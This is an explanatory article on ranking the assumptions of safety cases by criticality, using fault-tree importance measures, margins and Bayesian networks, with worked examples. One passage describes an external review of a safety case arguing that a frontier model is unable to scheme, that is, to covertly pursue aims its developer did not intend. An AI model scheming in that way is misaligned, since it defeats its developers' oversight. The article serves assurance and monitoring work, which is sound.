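# Ranking the assumptions of a safety case by criticality

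## What is a safety case assumption, and why rank them?

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write them in fields such as nuclear power, rail, aviation, defence and medicine, usually to persuade a regulator, a customer or their own management that a system can go into service. The usual definition, from a 2007 UK Ministry of Defence text, requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, quotes this definition, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies it to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models.

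Every safety case depends on assumptions, which are statements its argument needs to be true, whether or not anyone labelled them as assumptions. A large case can have hundreds, and the people running the system can closely monitor only some of them. Ranking assumptions by criticality (how much each one matters to the case, under some stated measure) is one way to choose which to monitor.

### The parts of the argument

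The top claim is the conclusion of the whole case, usually that the system is acceptably safe. Nobody can check that directly, so the authors break it into smaller and smaller subclaims until a test report or an analysis can support each one.

Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, reproduces a small textbook example. Its main claim is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. The support for this is that the engineers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated all identified hazards, and that they built the software to the integrity level those hazards call for. The claim about hazards rests on three subclaims, one for each hazard. The first hazard no longer exists, and the evidence for that is formal verification, a mathematical proof about the design. The second has a probability below one in a million per year, and the third below one in a thousand.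 The reasoning from subclaims to the claim above them can be wrong even when every subclaim is right. If there is a fourth hazard that nobody thought of, all three subclaims stay true and the system is still dangerous.

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, commonly in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) or Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, defines GSN in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). In GSN, claims are "goals", steps of reasoning are "strategies" and evidence items are "solutions", with further symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. CAE uses only the three elements in its name.

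### Where the assumptions are

Some assumptions are explicitly labelled as assumptions. In Graydon's example, an assumption node attached to the hazard-by-hazard step reads "All hazards have been identified". Astah's *Model Elements in GSN*, the manual of a drawing tool, defines this kind of node as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". So whoever writes the argument knows that it depends on the statement and has chosen not to argue for it at that point.

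Context nodes are harder to read. Nominally, they only explain terms, such as which system, hazard list or standard is meant. But Graydon points out that, on one influential reading, an author who adds a context node implicitly claims both that the document is what its name suggests (this really is the hazard list for this system) and that it has every property the argument below needs (the list is complete and correct). Everything below the node relies on both claims without repeating them. One insulin pump example cites "pump design documentation" as context. The doubts recorded against that reference include a mix-up over the document's version and patients altering the pump while they use it. A node that appears only to cite a document therefore also depends on an assumption about user behaviour.

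Evidence brings in assumptions too. Hawkins and colleagues list ways software testing can mislead: the test oracle (whatever decides if a test passed) may be faulty, the testers may have accidentally tested a different version, or the results may have become corrupted before analysis. Anyone who cites the test report assumes that none of this happened.

Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging cases on top of CAE, tries to make such conditions explicit. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) attach a sideclaim to a step of reasoning to state the conditions under which the step holds. Sideclaims typically concern scope, the fidelity of a model, the independence of two pieces of evidence, or completeness. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that a sideclaim is logically just one more premise, but they keep it separate because these conditions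 are often the main source of the remaining doubt, and people examine a premise more closely when it has its own box.

A safety case can also depend on assumptions that nobody wrote down. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review, taking about four person-months, of a case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case argues that the model is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit, but they found that it lacked some sideclaims and did not specify whether "the model" meant the language model alone or the model together with its memory, tools and guardrails. They also could not establish whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few teams or by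 all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. The argument must depend on some assumption about who uses the model and for what, but a ranking that starts from the diagram will not include it.

### A fragment with seven numbers

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) contains an example small enough to calculate by hand. It comes from a hypothetical safety case for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of harm from new kinds of cyberattack. Developers cannot test a model for attacks that nobody has invented yet, so the case depends on catching them after release. In one branch, the history of past attacks supports the claim that a new AI-enabled attack will do no more than $1 billion of damage in seven days. The example is the branch that justifies the seven-day limit, and its main claim is that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the AI system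 offline within that time.

Three subclaims support it: incident monitoring detects every novel cyberattack within one day, the developer revises the safety case within five days of the detection, and the system goes offline within one day of the top claim becoming false. The revision is included because someone has to work out that the new attack has broken the case. The three periods add up to seven days only if each activity starts as soon as the previous one ends, so the whole step has a sideclaim that this happens. Each subclaim also has its own evidence and a sideclaim about that evidence. For the shutdown, the evidence is a successful test of the emergency protocol, and the sideclaim is that the test was representative of real conditions.

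An assessor gives each of these seven statements a confidence from 0 to 1, which is their degree of belief that the statement is true. Doubt is 1 minus confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that these numbers are subjective judgements, preferably agreed on by several assessors, not measured frequencies. All the values below are hypothetical.

| Part of the fragment | What has to be true | Confidence |
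|---|---|---|
| Detection | Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 0.6 |
| Sideclaim on detection | The evidence for detection has a sound provenance | 0.8 |
| Revision | The developer revises the safety case within five days of detection | 0.9 |
| Sideclaim on revision | The evidence for revision has a sound provenance | 0.9 |
| Shutdown | The system is offline within one day of the top claim becoming false | 0.8 |
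| Sideclaim on shutdown | The test of the protocol was representative of real conditions | 0.7 |
| Sideclaim on the whole step | The three activities follow one another without delay | 0.8 |

The 0.6 for detection is the belief that the evidence would justify if its sideclaim held. Doubt about the sideclaim lowers that belief further, and the same is true for revision and shutdown. How the seven numbers combine depends on the structure of the argument.

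Two of the low values are explained by a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning. Detection within a day is in doubt because, historically, novel attacks launched without any AI went unnoticed for many weeks. The defeater for the shutdown is evidence that decision makers do not follow the protocol when they are under pressure to keep a system online.

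A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, an undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence itself is sound. The pressure on decision makers rebuts the sideclaim that the test was representative, and so undercuts the inference from the test to the shutdown. The test may well have succeeded, but nobody stood to lose money when it took place. Under Assurance 2.0, a team has to refute a defeater, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or knowingly accept it as a residual doubt.

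### Strengthening before release, monitoring after it

A reader of the table above might want to know where more work before release would raise confidence most (strengthening), or which assumption most needs watching once the system is in use (monitoring). These are different questions, but they are similar enough that someone could easily reuse a ranking made for strengthening as a monitoring list.

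Most of the methods help a team decide what to strengthen. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* ranks defeaters by the order in which a team should investigate them, based partly on the effort each investigation takes. Bloomfield and Rushby want to know how sensitive the conclusion is to each part of the argument, so that a team can weigh the cost of gathering evidence against the confidence gained. Monitoring has had less attention, but it is close to the central question of Diemert's (2026) dissertation, *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, which is about cases that take in live data from operations. Diemert asks whether the team is confident in the claims "made by this version of the case".

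The basic tool for monitoring is the safety performance indicator, a measurement taken in operation and compared with a threshold to show whether a claim or assumption still holds. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous systems, requires these indicators as a systematic way to detect violations of safety claims. The paper also borrows two terms from earlier work, the "world as imagined" for what a safety case starts from and the "world as observed" for what operation shows. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) links each indicator to particular claims, assumptions and pieces of evidence, so that a bad reading shows which part of the argument is affected. In the cyberattack fragment, an obvious indicator would be the time between the start of an attack and the first alert,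 with a threshold of 24 hours. A single reading of 60 hours would make the detection subclaim false, even if the evidence looked good at release.

The assumptions most worth strengthening before release can differ from those most worth monitoring in operation, and a proof is the clearest example. Suppose a safety case depends on a machine-checked proof that a piece of software can never issue a certain command. The proof may be vital, with the top claim having no support without it. It is also open to some doubt because, as Graydon notes, the proof checker might be faulty or someone might have used it improperly. That doubt will be the same three years after release, so the remedy is to run a second checker before release. Monitoring the proof in operation would teach the team nothing as long as the code stays the same, and if the code changes, the team needs a new proof. But the traffic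 the system handles, or the way people use it, may drift every month. An assumption about traffic could therefore be the better one to monitor with an indicator, even if it contributes much less to the argument than the proof does.

Strengthening and monitoring also call for different treatment of settled questions. For strengthening, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives the sensible rule that a team need not investigate a defeater again after proving it valid or false. This saves effort before release, but it would be a mistake in monitoring, because some defeaters that were ruled out can later become valid. For example, a developer might show convincingly, using last year's attacks, that its monitoring catches everything within a day, and attackers might then change their methods. The paper does recognise that new threats can emerge after deployment. It suggests adding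 a category of "contextual doubt" to Assurance 2.0, for doubts about the outside world that the developer does not control, and names monitoring in operation as one way to manage them.

High confidence also means something different in each case. Someone looking for places to strengthen the fragment would pass over the revision subclaim, because its confidence is already 0.9 and can't rise much. But that confidence could fall a long way if the team that revises the safety case lost its two most experienced people, or faced four incidents in the same week, because the team would then miss its five-day limit. If anything, high confidence at release makes people less likely to watch for this.

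With frontier AI, some of the drift comes from the developer. Barrett and colleagues observe that situational awareness (roughly, a model's grasp of its own circumstances) and some of the abilities behind stealth also make an AI product more useful. So the company whose safety case says the model lacks these abilities is working to build them into its models. The reviewers conclude that the case should include a sub-argument explaining what observed behaviour would invalidate the case. Extra testing before release could not replace this sub-argument, because the results would describe a model that the company intends to improve.

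The answers are sometimes the same. In the fragment, detection within one day is a strong candidate on both counts, because it has the lowest confidence of the seven and depends on what attackers do next. It is also the hardest of the three subclaims to monitor. An indicator that counts the hours from attack to alert omits attacks that never set off an alert, so its readings could look excellent for months while the subclaim was false. The team would have to learn about the missed attacks some other way, for instance from victims' reports that arrive weeks later.

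## How does the structure of an argument show which assumptions matter most?

A diagram of the argument gives some idea of criticality before anyone assigns a number. The easiest measure is the number of claims that depend on an assumption. If three branches of a safety case rely on the same hazard list, an error in the list damages all three, while an error in one test report damages only the claims above that report. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* uses this count as one factor in choosing which defeaters to investigate first. It recommends starting with those highest in the argument, because fixing one may change the argument so much that the doubts below it no longer apply. That advice is of little use for monitoring, where nobody plans to rebuild the argument.

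Counting the claims above an assumption can also mislead. In the cyberattack fragment, the sideclaim that the three activities follow one another without delay has one claim above it, the seven-day limit, while the sideclaim that the shutdown test was representative has two, the shutdown subclaim and the seven-day limit. The seven-day limit loses its support if either sideclaim is false. A more useful test is whether the argument has another way to reach its conclusion when the assumption fails.

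### Finding the failure sets

A failure set is a minimal group of assumptions whose joint failure removes the support for the top claim. If any one of them holds, the failure of the others is not enough to remove that support. Reliability engineers call the equivalent group of component failures a minimal cut set. They find these sets with a fault tree, a diagram that works down from an unwanted "top event" to the combinations of basic failures that would cause it. *BFL* (2022), which presents a logic for reasoning about fault trees, dates fault trees to the early 1960s.

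Negating every claim in a safety argument turns it into a fault tree. The top event is then "the top claim has lost its support", which is weaker than "the system is unsafe", since a system can stay safe even when the argument for its safety fails. If a claim needs all of its subclaims and sideclaims, the failure of any one removes its support, so the tree has an OR gate. If any one of several lines of support would be enough, all of them have to fail, so the tree has an AND gate.

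Take a made-up case for the claim that a developer will shut down an AI system within two days of a new kind of attack. It rests on three assumptions:

- A: the shutdown procedure works within a day, even under commercial pressure.
- B: the developer's own monitoring detects the attack within a day.
- C: other companies, which share incident reports, alert the developer within a day.

Either B or C is enough for detection. The claim therefore loses its support if A fails, or if B and C both fail, and the failure sets are {A} and {B, C}. The group {A, B} would also bring the claim down, but it isn't a failure set because A can do that alone. So A is a single-point assumption, while B and C back each other up. (If both warnings came from the same supplier's software, the backup would be partly an illusion, which is a problem for Bayesian networks.)

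*BFL* also defines a minimal path set, a smallest group of events that guarantees the top event won't happen as long as none of them occurs. In the example, the claim keeps its support if A and B hold, or if A and C hold. A team that could reliably verify A and B would not strictly need to monitor C, but if B then failed, nobody might know whether the other companies were still sending reports. A backup like C can lapse unnoticed for years because nothing goes wrong while B holds. Once C has lapsed, B is a single-point assumption, and a ranking made at release is out of date.

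Three assumptions are easy to analyse by hand, but *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) reports that some large trees have more than a million minimal cut sets. Software leaves out sets whose probability is below a cutoff, such as one in a trillion. This is harmless when estimating today's risk but less safe when choosing what to monitor. A set may fall below the cutoff only because everyone was very sure of one member at release, and that member may later fail.

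Minimal cut sets can also miss possible causes when investigating a failure that has already happened. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) compares them with a formal definition of when one event causes another. Any event in a minimal cut set is a possible cause, but unless the tree meets certain conditions, an event outside every minimal cut set can also be a cause.

### Three measures of criticality

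Failure sets put A above B, but they cannot separate B from C, or one single-point assumption from another. For that the assessor needs confidence values. Let *c* be the confidence in one assumption and *T* the confidence in the top claim. Let *T*₁ be what *T* would become if the assumption were certain, and *T*₀ what it would become if the assumption were false. Then:

- Sensitivity = *T*₁ − *T*₀. This is the change in *T* per unit of change in *c*.
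- Loss on failure = *T* − *T*₀ = *c* × sensitivity.
- Gain on confirmation = *T*₁ − *T* = (1 − *c*) × sensitivity.

The second and third formulas follow from *T* = *c* × *T*₁ + (1 − *c*) × *T*₀, and loss and gain always add up to the sensitivity. These results treat the assumptions as independent, so evidence about one doesn't change confidence in the others.

Suppose the confidences in A, B and C are 0.95, 0.8 and 0.7. Detection fails only if B and C both fail, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so *T* = 0.95 × 0.94 = 0.893. *T* would drop to 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 if B were false and rise to 0.95 if B were certain.

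| Assumption | Confidence | Sensitivity | Loss on failure | Gain on confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (shutdown) | 0.95 | 0.940 | 0.893 | 0.047 |
| B (own monitoring) | 0.80 | 0.285 | 0.228 | 0.057 |
| C (shared reports) | 0.70 | 0.190 | 0.133 | 0.057 |

If the team has time for only one more study before release, it should study B or C, which have the larger gain. A single indicator should go on A, whose loss on failure is about four times B's. C has the lowest confidence but also the smallest loss on failure. If C did fail, B's loss on failure would rise from 0.228 to 0.76, so the team would have to recalculate the ranking whenever an indicator showed that one assumption in a pair had failed.

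*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) runs a similar experiment on a single assumption, lowering confidence in it from full belief through partial belief to total disbelief and recalculating the top claim each time. As confidence fell, the top claim became less credible and the assessment of it less firm.

These measures closely resemble the "importance measures" that reliability engineers use to rank the basic events of a fault tree. Haugen and Rausand's *Importance of Basic Events* defines importance measures using the probability of the top event, *Q*, which for a safety case is 1 − *T*. Below, *Q*(fails) is that probability when the assumption is false, and *Q*(holds) is the probability when it is true.

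| Importance measure | Formula | Equivalent for a safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum | *Q*(fails) − *Q*(holds) | Sensitivity |
| Improvement potential | *Q* − *Q*(holds) | Gain on confirmation |
| Risk achievement worth | *Q*(fails) ÷ *Q* | 1 + loss ÷ *Q* |
| Risk reduction worth | *Q* ÷ *Q*(holds) | *Q* ÷ (*Q* − gain) |
| Fussell–Vesely | Probability that at least one failure set containing the assumption has failed, given the top event | Roughly gain ÷ *Q*, if doubts are small |

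For any one safety case, *Q* is the same for every assumption, so risk achievement worth gives the same order as loss on failure, and risk reduction worth gives the same order as gain on confirmation. Risk achievement worth is the natural choice for monitoring, and nuclear plants use it for that. Haugen and Rausand describe it as indicating how important it is to keep an event's probability at its current level.

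Birnbaum's measure ignores an event's own probability and depends only on the rest of the tree. Haugen and Rausand suggest that this may be a weakness, but for monitoring it could be closer to an advantage, since confidence in an assumption can fall after release. They also describe a sensible use for the measure when good data take a lot of time or money to collect. An analyst can calculate it from rough estimates, then look for better data on the events that score highest.

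### The seven numbers, multiplied

The cyberattack fragment has no backups. The seven-day limit needs all seven statements, so the fault tree is a single OR gate with seven failure sets of one member each. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* combines the values by multiplication, assuming independence:

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.174

This is the confidence in the fragment's main claim, which stands in for the top claim here. If any statement is false, the product is zero, so *T*₀ = 0 for every statement. If a statement becomes certain, its factor *c* becomes 1, so *T*₁ = *T* ÷ *c*.

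| Statement | Confidence | Sensitivity | Gain on confirmation | Loss on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.6 | 0.290 | 0.116 | 0.174 |
| Sideclaim on shutdown | 0.7 | 0.249 | 0.075 | 0.174 |
| Shutdown; sideclaim on detection; sideclaim on the whole step | 0.8 each | 0.218 each | 0.044 each | 0.174 each |
| Revision; sideclaim on revision | 0.9 each | 0.194 each | 0.019 each | 0.174 each |

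Gain on confirmation ranks the statements for strengthening from lowest confidence to highest, starting with detection, so it adds no information to the original seven numbers. Sensitivity gives the same order, with detection highest because the other six statements are, taken together, stronger than any other set of six.

When every assumption is necessary, the argument fails if any one of them is false, so its structure cannot rank them. They have to be ranked by how likely each is to fail in operation or by how much harm its failure would cause. The two sideclaims about the provenance of evidence, for example, concern records that already exist, so they are much less likely than detection to start failing after release. An hour's delay in shutting down and a three-week delay in detecting an attack would each make a subclaim false, so they count equally in the multiplication, although the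 second is far worse.

The paper's worked example raises confidence only partway to full confirmation. It assumes that refuting the doubt about detection would raise confidence in detection from 0.6 to 0.85, and that refuting the doubt about shutdown would raise confidence in the shutdown subclaim from 0.8 to 0.9. The paper reports that overall confidence would rise by 0.08 and 0.03 respectively, but it calculates these from rounded figures, and the exact increases are 0.073 and 0.022. It also says the shutdown doubt affects the sideclaim, which has a confidence of 0.7, but applies the improvement to the subclaim. Adding 0.1 to the sideclaim instead would raise overall confidence by 0.025, so the detection doubt would still rank first.

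Confidence values this low also rule out adding up the probabilities of the failure sets to get the probability of the top event, as fault tree software often does. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider this method accurate when the basic probabilities are below about 0.1, but the seven doubts in the fragment add up to 1.5, which is impossible as a probability. The approximation in the Fussell–Vesely row is also inaccurate here, since detection has a Fussell–Vesely importance of 0.48 but its gain divided by *Q* is only 0.14. These measures should therefore be calculated exactly for a safety case with substantial doubts.

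At the other extreme, the order by gain becomes unreliable. According to the paper, the seven values would have to average about 0.993 for the fragment to reach an overall confidence of 0.95. Each gain would then be around 0.007, and the order would depend on whether an assessor wrote 0.992 or 0.994. Nobody can make subjective judgements that precisely. So when a fragment is strong enough to support release, the gains are of little help in deciding what to monitor afterwards.

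### How far can an assumption drift?

Loss on failure treats an assumption as either true or false, but many assumptions are about rates that can get gradually worse. Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat, in *Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate The Maintenance of Safety Cases*, calculate how much worse a rate can get before a safety requirement breaks. Their method starts from a fault tree with a current failure probability for each basic event and a maximum permitted probability for the top event. After finding the minimal cut sets, the engineers take one event at a time, hold the others constant, and work out the highest probability that this event could have without breaking the requirement. Its margin is:

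(highest allowed probability − current probability) ÷ current probability

The event with the smallest margin ranks first. The developers then pick from the list the events most likely to change, and add any that the calculation missed. This second step matters a lot for monitoring because the calculation doesn't account for how likely each event is to drift.

The example is the control unit of a hypothetical aircraft braking system. The unit has two channels, each with its own electronics and power supply, a switch between the channels, and a monitor that reports whether the unit is working. The probability that faults in the unit cause a loss of braking commands must stay below 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per flight, and the current estimate is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. The table shows the margins next to those from an extended version of the method by Jaradat and Bate, in *Deriving Hierarchical Safety Contracts*.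 In the extended version, every event can get worse at once.

| Event | Current probability | Margin, one event changing | Margin, all events changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor wrongly reports a failure | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 39 | 21 |
| Switch stuck between channels | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 48 | 21 |
| Electronics of one channel fail | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 965 | 5.8 |
| Power supply of one channel fails | 6.75 × 10⁻⁵ | 2,145 | 3.7 |
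| Switch stuck on one channel | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | about 11,140 | 3.7 |

(For the last event, the original paper prints a single-event margin of 51,182, but its own formula gives about 11,140. The rank is the same.)

The first two events in the single-event column are single points of failure, and they have by far the smallest margins. The electronics fail nearly 200 times as often as the monitor but rank below it because the other channel backs them up. The margin accounts for both the structure of the tree and the actual rates, which neither failure sets nor loss on failure does alone.

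Jaradat and colleagues record each margin in a safety contract, a guarantee that holds under listed conditions. The monitor's contract guarantees that the top event stays within 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ if the monitor's failure probability rises by no more than a stated amount, no other event gets worse, the monitor still fails independently of everything else, and the logic of the tree stays the same. The contract also has a version number and the name of a goal in the safety argument, so engineers know which goal to revisit if the monitor exceeds its limit. The printed contract mistakenly gives the new total failure probability as the permitted increase, so anyone who took it literally could let the top event go slightly over the requirement.

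The condition that nothing else gets worse is a serious restriction because, as Jaradat and Bate point out, a change to one channel's power supply would probably come with the same change to the other's. They also note that the original method gives no margins for intermediate events, such as the loss of a whole channel, and ignores that one event can appear in several places in the tree. Their extension shares the permitted increase among all the events, which nearly reverses the order. The monitor drops from first to joint seventh on a list that now includes intermediate events, and the power supplies move from fourth to first.

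Most of this reversal comes from the rule for sharing. The top event's probability could rise about 22-fold before breaking the requirement. Under the extended method, a single-point event can also rise 22-fold, but two events that must fail together can each rise only about 4.7-fold, because 4.7 × 4.7 is roughly 22. Backed-up events therefore get small margins almost automatically. The new margins are better read as allowances for a gradual decline across the whole system, and they don't show that the power supplies have become more critical than the monitor. If the engineers expect only the power supplies to change, a third version of the calculation gives the power supplies a margin of 18.6. A power supply's margin is thus 2,145, 18.6 or 3.7, depending on what else might change, and a team choosing an alarm threshold has to decide which situation it expects.

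In *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, Jaradat and Punnekkat rank components by risk achievement worth to decide which to monitor. They calculate margins for those components and compare each contract's maximum failure rate with the rate observed in operation. Their example is a driverless factory vehicle that must not lose its ability to detect obstacles. Three single-point events tie with a risk achievement worth of about 13.6 million: failure of the control system, a wiring fault between it and the battery, and failure to switch away from a dead battery. Faults in the two laser sensors, which back each other up, score 26. The three events tie for the same reason as the seven in the cyberattack fragment.

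The margins break the tie, with 0.6 for the wiring, 1.0 for the battery switch and 7.5 for the control system. On these numbers the wiring should come first, since its failure rate can rise by only 60%. Jaradat and Punnekkat instead assume, to keep the example clear, that the engineers give the control system top priority, followed by the sensors. The example gives no reason for overruling the calculation, but a real monitoring list should. Engineers may have a good one, for instance if they trust the published failure rate for wiring much more than the one for the control system.

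It also matters whether anyone could observe the threshold being crossed. The contract for the control system allows at most 3.41 × 10⁻¹² failures per hour, or one failure in about 33 million years of operation. No fleet could measure a rate that low, and a single failure would break the contract. The limit seems to be this strict because of a mix-up of units, since the calculation compares failure probabilities over a year with an hourly limit. With matching units, the threshold would be close to one failure in ten million hours, and a fleet of 1,000 vehicles would accumulate that many hours in a little over a year.

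## How do Bayesian networks rank assumptions, including those that share a cause?

The measures in the last section treat assumptions as independent, which is often wrong. Two warning systems may run on the same supplier's software, or one engineer may have approved half the test reports. A Bayesian network can represent such connections. *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2021) defines a Bayesian network as a set of variables, each with a finite number of states, joined by arrows that never form a loop, with a table of probabilities for each variable.

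Gattani (2023), in *Experimental Design using Bayesian Network Simulation-based Assurance Cases*, explains the parts of a Bayesian network using the example of a lawn. The variables, or nodes, are rain, the sprinkler and wet grass. Arrows, or arcs, run from rain and the sprinkler to wet grass, because either can wet the grass. Another arc runs from rain to the sprinkler, because people rarely water a lawn in the rain. Each node has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. In the table for wet grass, the probability that the grass is wet is 0.99 with both rain and the sprinkler, 0.9 with the sprinkler alone, 0.8 with rain alone and 0 with neither.

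Software can then calculate in either direction, from rain to the probability of wet grass or from wet grass to the probability of rain. In a network for a safety case, the nodes are claims, assumptions and pieces of evidence, and most are either true or false. To find an assumption's loss on failure, the analyst sets its node to false and sees how far confidence in the top claim drops. Because the software also calculates backwards, from effect to cause, the same step can lower confidence in a second assumption that shares a cause with the first.

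Some tools rank assumptions automatically. Gattani uses GeNIe, as do Nešić and colleagues. This program calculates how fast the probability of a chosen node changes with each number in the network. If an assumption has no arrows into it and nobody has entered any observations, this rate is the sensitivity defined in the last section. Nešić and colleagues use the tool to decide what to strengthen, by finding the belief whose improvement would most raise confidence in the top claim. To rank assumptions for monitoring instead, multiply each assumption's sensitivity by the confidence in it, which gives the loss on failure.

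### Noisy-OR and noisy-AND

Probability tables grow quickly as supports are added. If all seven statements of the cyberattack fragment fed directly into the seven-day limit, the limit's table would have 128 rows. Most rows would require an estimate for a strange combination, such as how likely the limit is to hold if the third and fifth statements are false and the rest are true. Noisy gates replace the table with a formula that needs one number for each support and one for the step as a whole. Gattani notes that the number of estimates then grows in proportion to the number of supports, not exponentially.

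Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, use two of these gates. Noisy-OR is for supports that can each back the claim alone:

confidence = 1 − (1 − *k*) × (1 − *x*₁*v*₁) × (1 − *x*₂*v*₂) × …

Here *x* is the confidence in a support, and *v* is its link strength, or how strongly the support would back the claim if the support were true. The leakage *k* is the confidence in the claim that would remain without any of the listed supports. The wet-grass table is almost a noisy-OR. With both causes present, link strengths of 0.9 and 0.8 and no leakage give 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98, compared with 0.99 in the table.

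In the example that Hobbs and colleagues give, two pieces of evidence support the claim that a complex algorithm is correct. The assessors have 0.9 confidence that engineers ran and recorded the tests properly, but a link strength of only 0.17, because no finite set of tests covers every state of the algorithm. The formal proof has a link strength of 1, but no expert has checked it yet, so confidence in it is 0.5. Without leakage, confidence in the claim is:

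1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.17) × (1 − 0.5 × 1) = 1 − 0.847 × 0.5 ≈ 0.58

Certainty about the tests would raise confidence only to 0.585, while certainty about the proof would raise it to 1. The proof also has the larger loss on failure, because confidence would fall to about 0.15 if the proof were wrong but only to 0.5 if the tests were worthless.

So the proof ranks first on both measures, though a proof about unchanged code is still a poor choice for monitoring. Once an expert has confirmed the proof, confidence in the claim is 1 whatever happens to the tests, so the tests' loss on failure is zero. This is because the link strength is exactly 1, which rules out a correct proof of the wrong property. Even with a link strength of 0.95, the tests' loss on failure would be less than 0.01.

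Noisy-AND is for claims that need all of their supports:

confidence = (1 − *k*) × (1 − (1 − *x*₁)*v*₁) × (1 − (1 − *x*₂)*v*₂) × …

Here *v* measures how much a false support lowers confidence in the claim, and *k*, the leakage, is the doubt that remains even when every support is true. Hobbs and colleagues apply this model to the claim that a system's hazards have adequate mitigation, which requires that the engineers have identified all the hazards and mitigated each one. They set *k* to 0.1, so confidence in the claim cannot exceed 0.9 even if both supports are certain.

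With link strengths of 1 and no leakage, noisy-AND is plain multiplication, the method used for the cyberattack fragment, where all seven statements tied on loss on failure. Lower link strengths can break the tie. For example, even if the evidence for detection had a dubious provenance, the developer might still be able to detect attacks within a day. If an assessor therefore gives the two sideclaims on provenance a link strength of 0.5 and leaves the other five statements at 1, confidence in the seven-day limit rises from 0.174 to 0.207. The loss on failure is then 0.092 for the sideclaim on detection, 0.098 for the one on revision, and 0.207 for each of the other five statements.

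A leakage of *k* multiplies every sensitivity within a step by 1 − *k*, so it cannot change the order within that step. But a large leakage in a noisy-OR makes everything below it look less critical, because the claim seems able to hold without its evidence. The leakage is then also an assumption, one that the diagram doesn't show and nobody monitors.

*A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates how much work this takes. Each step requires two choices (the type of gate and the leakage), each support needs a link strength, and each piece of evidence needs a confidence. A case with about 350 nodes requires as many as 971 choices. If software fills in defaults for four steps out of five, the work takes an estimated 14 hours on average, about 11 of them spent on the evidence at an assumed five minutes per item.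 But the defaults give all the supports of a claim equal link strengths, which loses the information that broke the tie above. A team that wants a monitoring list should therefore set the link strengths of the leading candidates by hand.

### From an argument to a network

A safety argument already looks like a network, so people may want to convert it directly into a Bayesian network. Some companies keep both. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes a GSN version for external auditors, who expect that format, and a Bayesian network to convince the company's own safety engineers.

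In *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases*, Denney, Pai and Habli start from a GSN fragment which claims that the autopilot of an experimental unmanned aircraft at NASA correctly calculates the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. They list the sources of uncertainty, including the airspeed probe's calibration, an expert review of the formula and a proof about the code, and give each a node. The nodes have five states, from "very low" to "very high" confidence. Where several nodes feed into another, they take a weighted average.

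Averaging strongly affects the ranking because the result's sensitivity to each assumption equals that assumption's weight. The ranking therefore mostly reproduces the weights that the assessors chose. For example, confidence that the computation is correct centres on the plain average of confidence in the specification and confidence in the proof. If both are 0.9 and confidence in the proof then falls to zero, the average is still 0.45, whereas multiplying them would give zero.

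Nešić and colleagues instead turn every goal, step of reasoning, assumption and piece of evidence into a node, and arrows run from the premises and the reasoning to the conclusion. The conclusion has probability 1 if all of these hold and 0 otherwise. They argue that nobody can reliably estimate how likely a conclusion is when a premise is false, and that a premise the conclusion doesn't need should be left out. Their method deliberately gives a lower limit on confidence, partly in response to Graydon and Holloway's finding that earlier methods could leave confidence high after a crucial premise had failed.

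The lower limit is a cautious basis for a release decision, but it helps little in deciding what to monitor. In their example, a review has a belief of 0.9, testing 0.95, formal verification 0.99, and four claims about tools and staff 0.99 each. The network gives the top claim 0.81, the product of the seven numbers, so all seven have the same loss on failure, as in the cyberattack fragment. The rule about unnecessary premises also fits badly with backups, which engineers include so that a claim survives the loss of one. Finally, the method gives labelled assumptions a probability of 1, which anyone who wants to rank them must first undo.

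Bloomfield and Rushby object to automatic conversion in general because an argument does not record how its subclaims depend on one another, so a program cannot extract these dependencies from it. The kind of network that Denney and colleagues build copies the argument tree, with an arrow from each claim to its parent. Bloomfield and Rushby think this kind of network brings in the complexity of Bayesian networks "while lacking their chief merit", the ability to model dependencies. Denney and colleagues list the validity of their independence assumptions as an open question.

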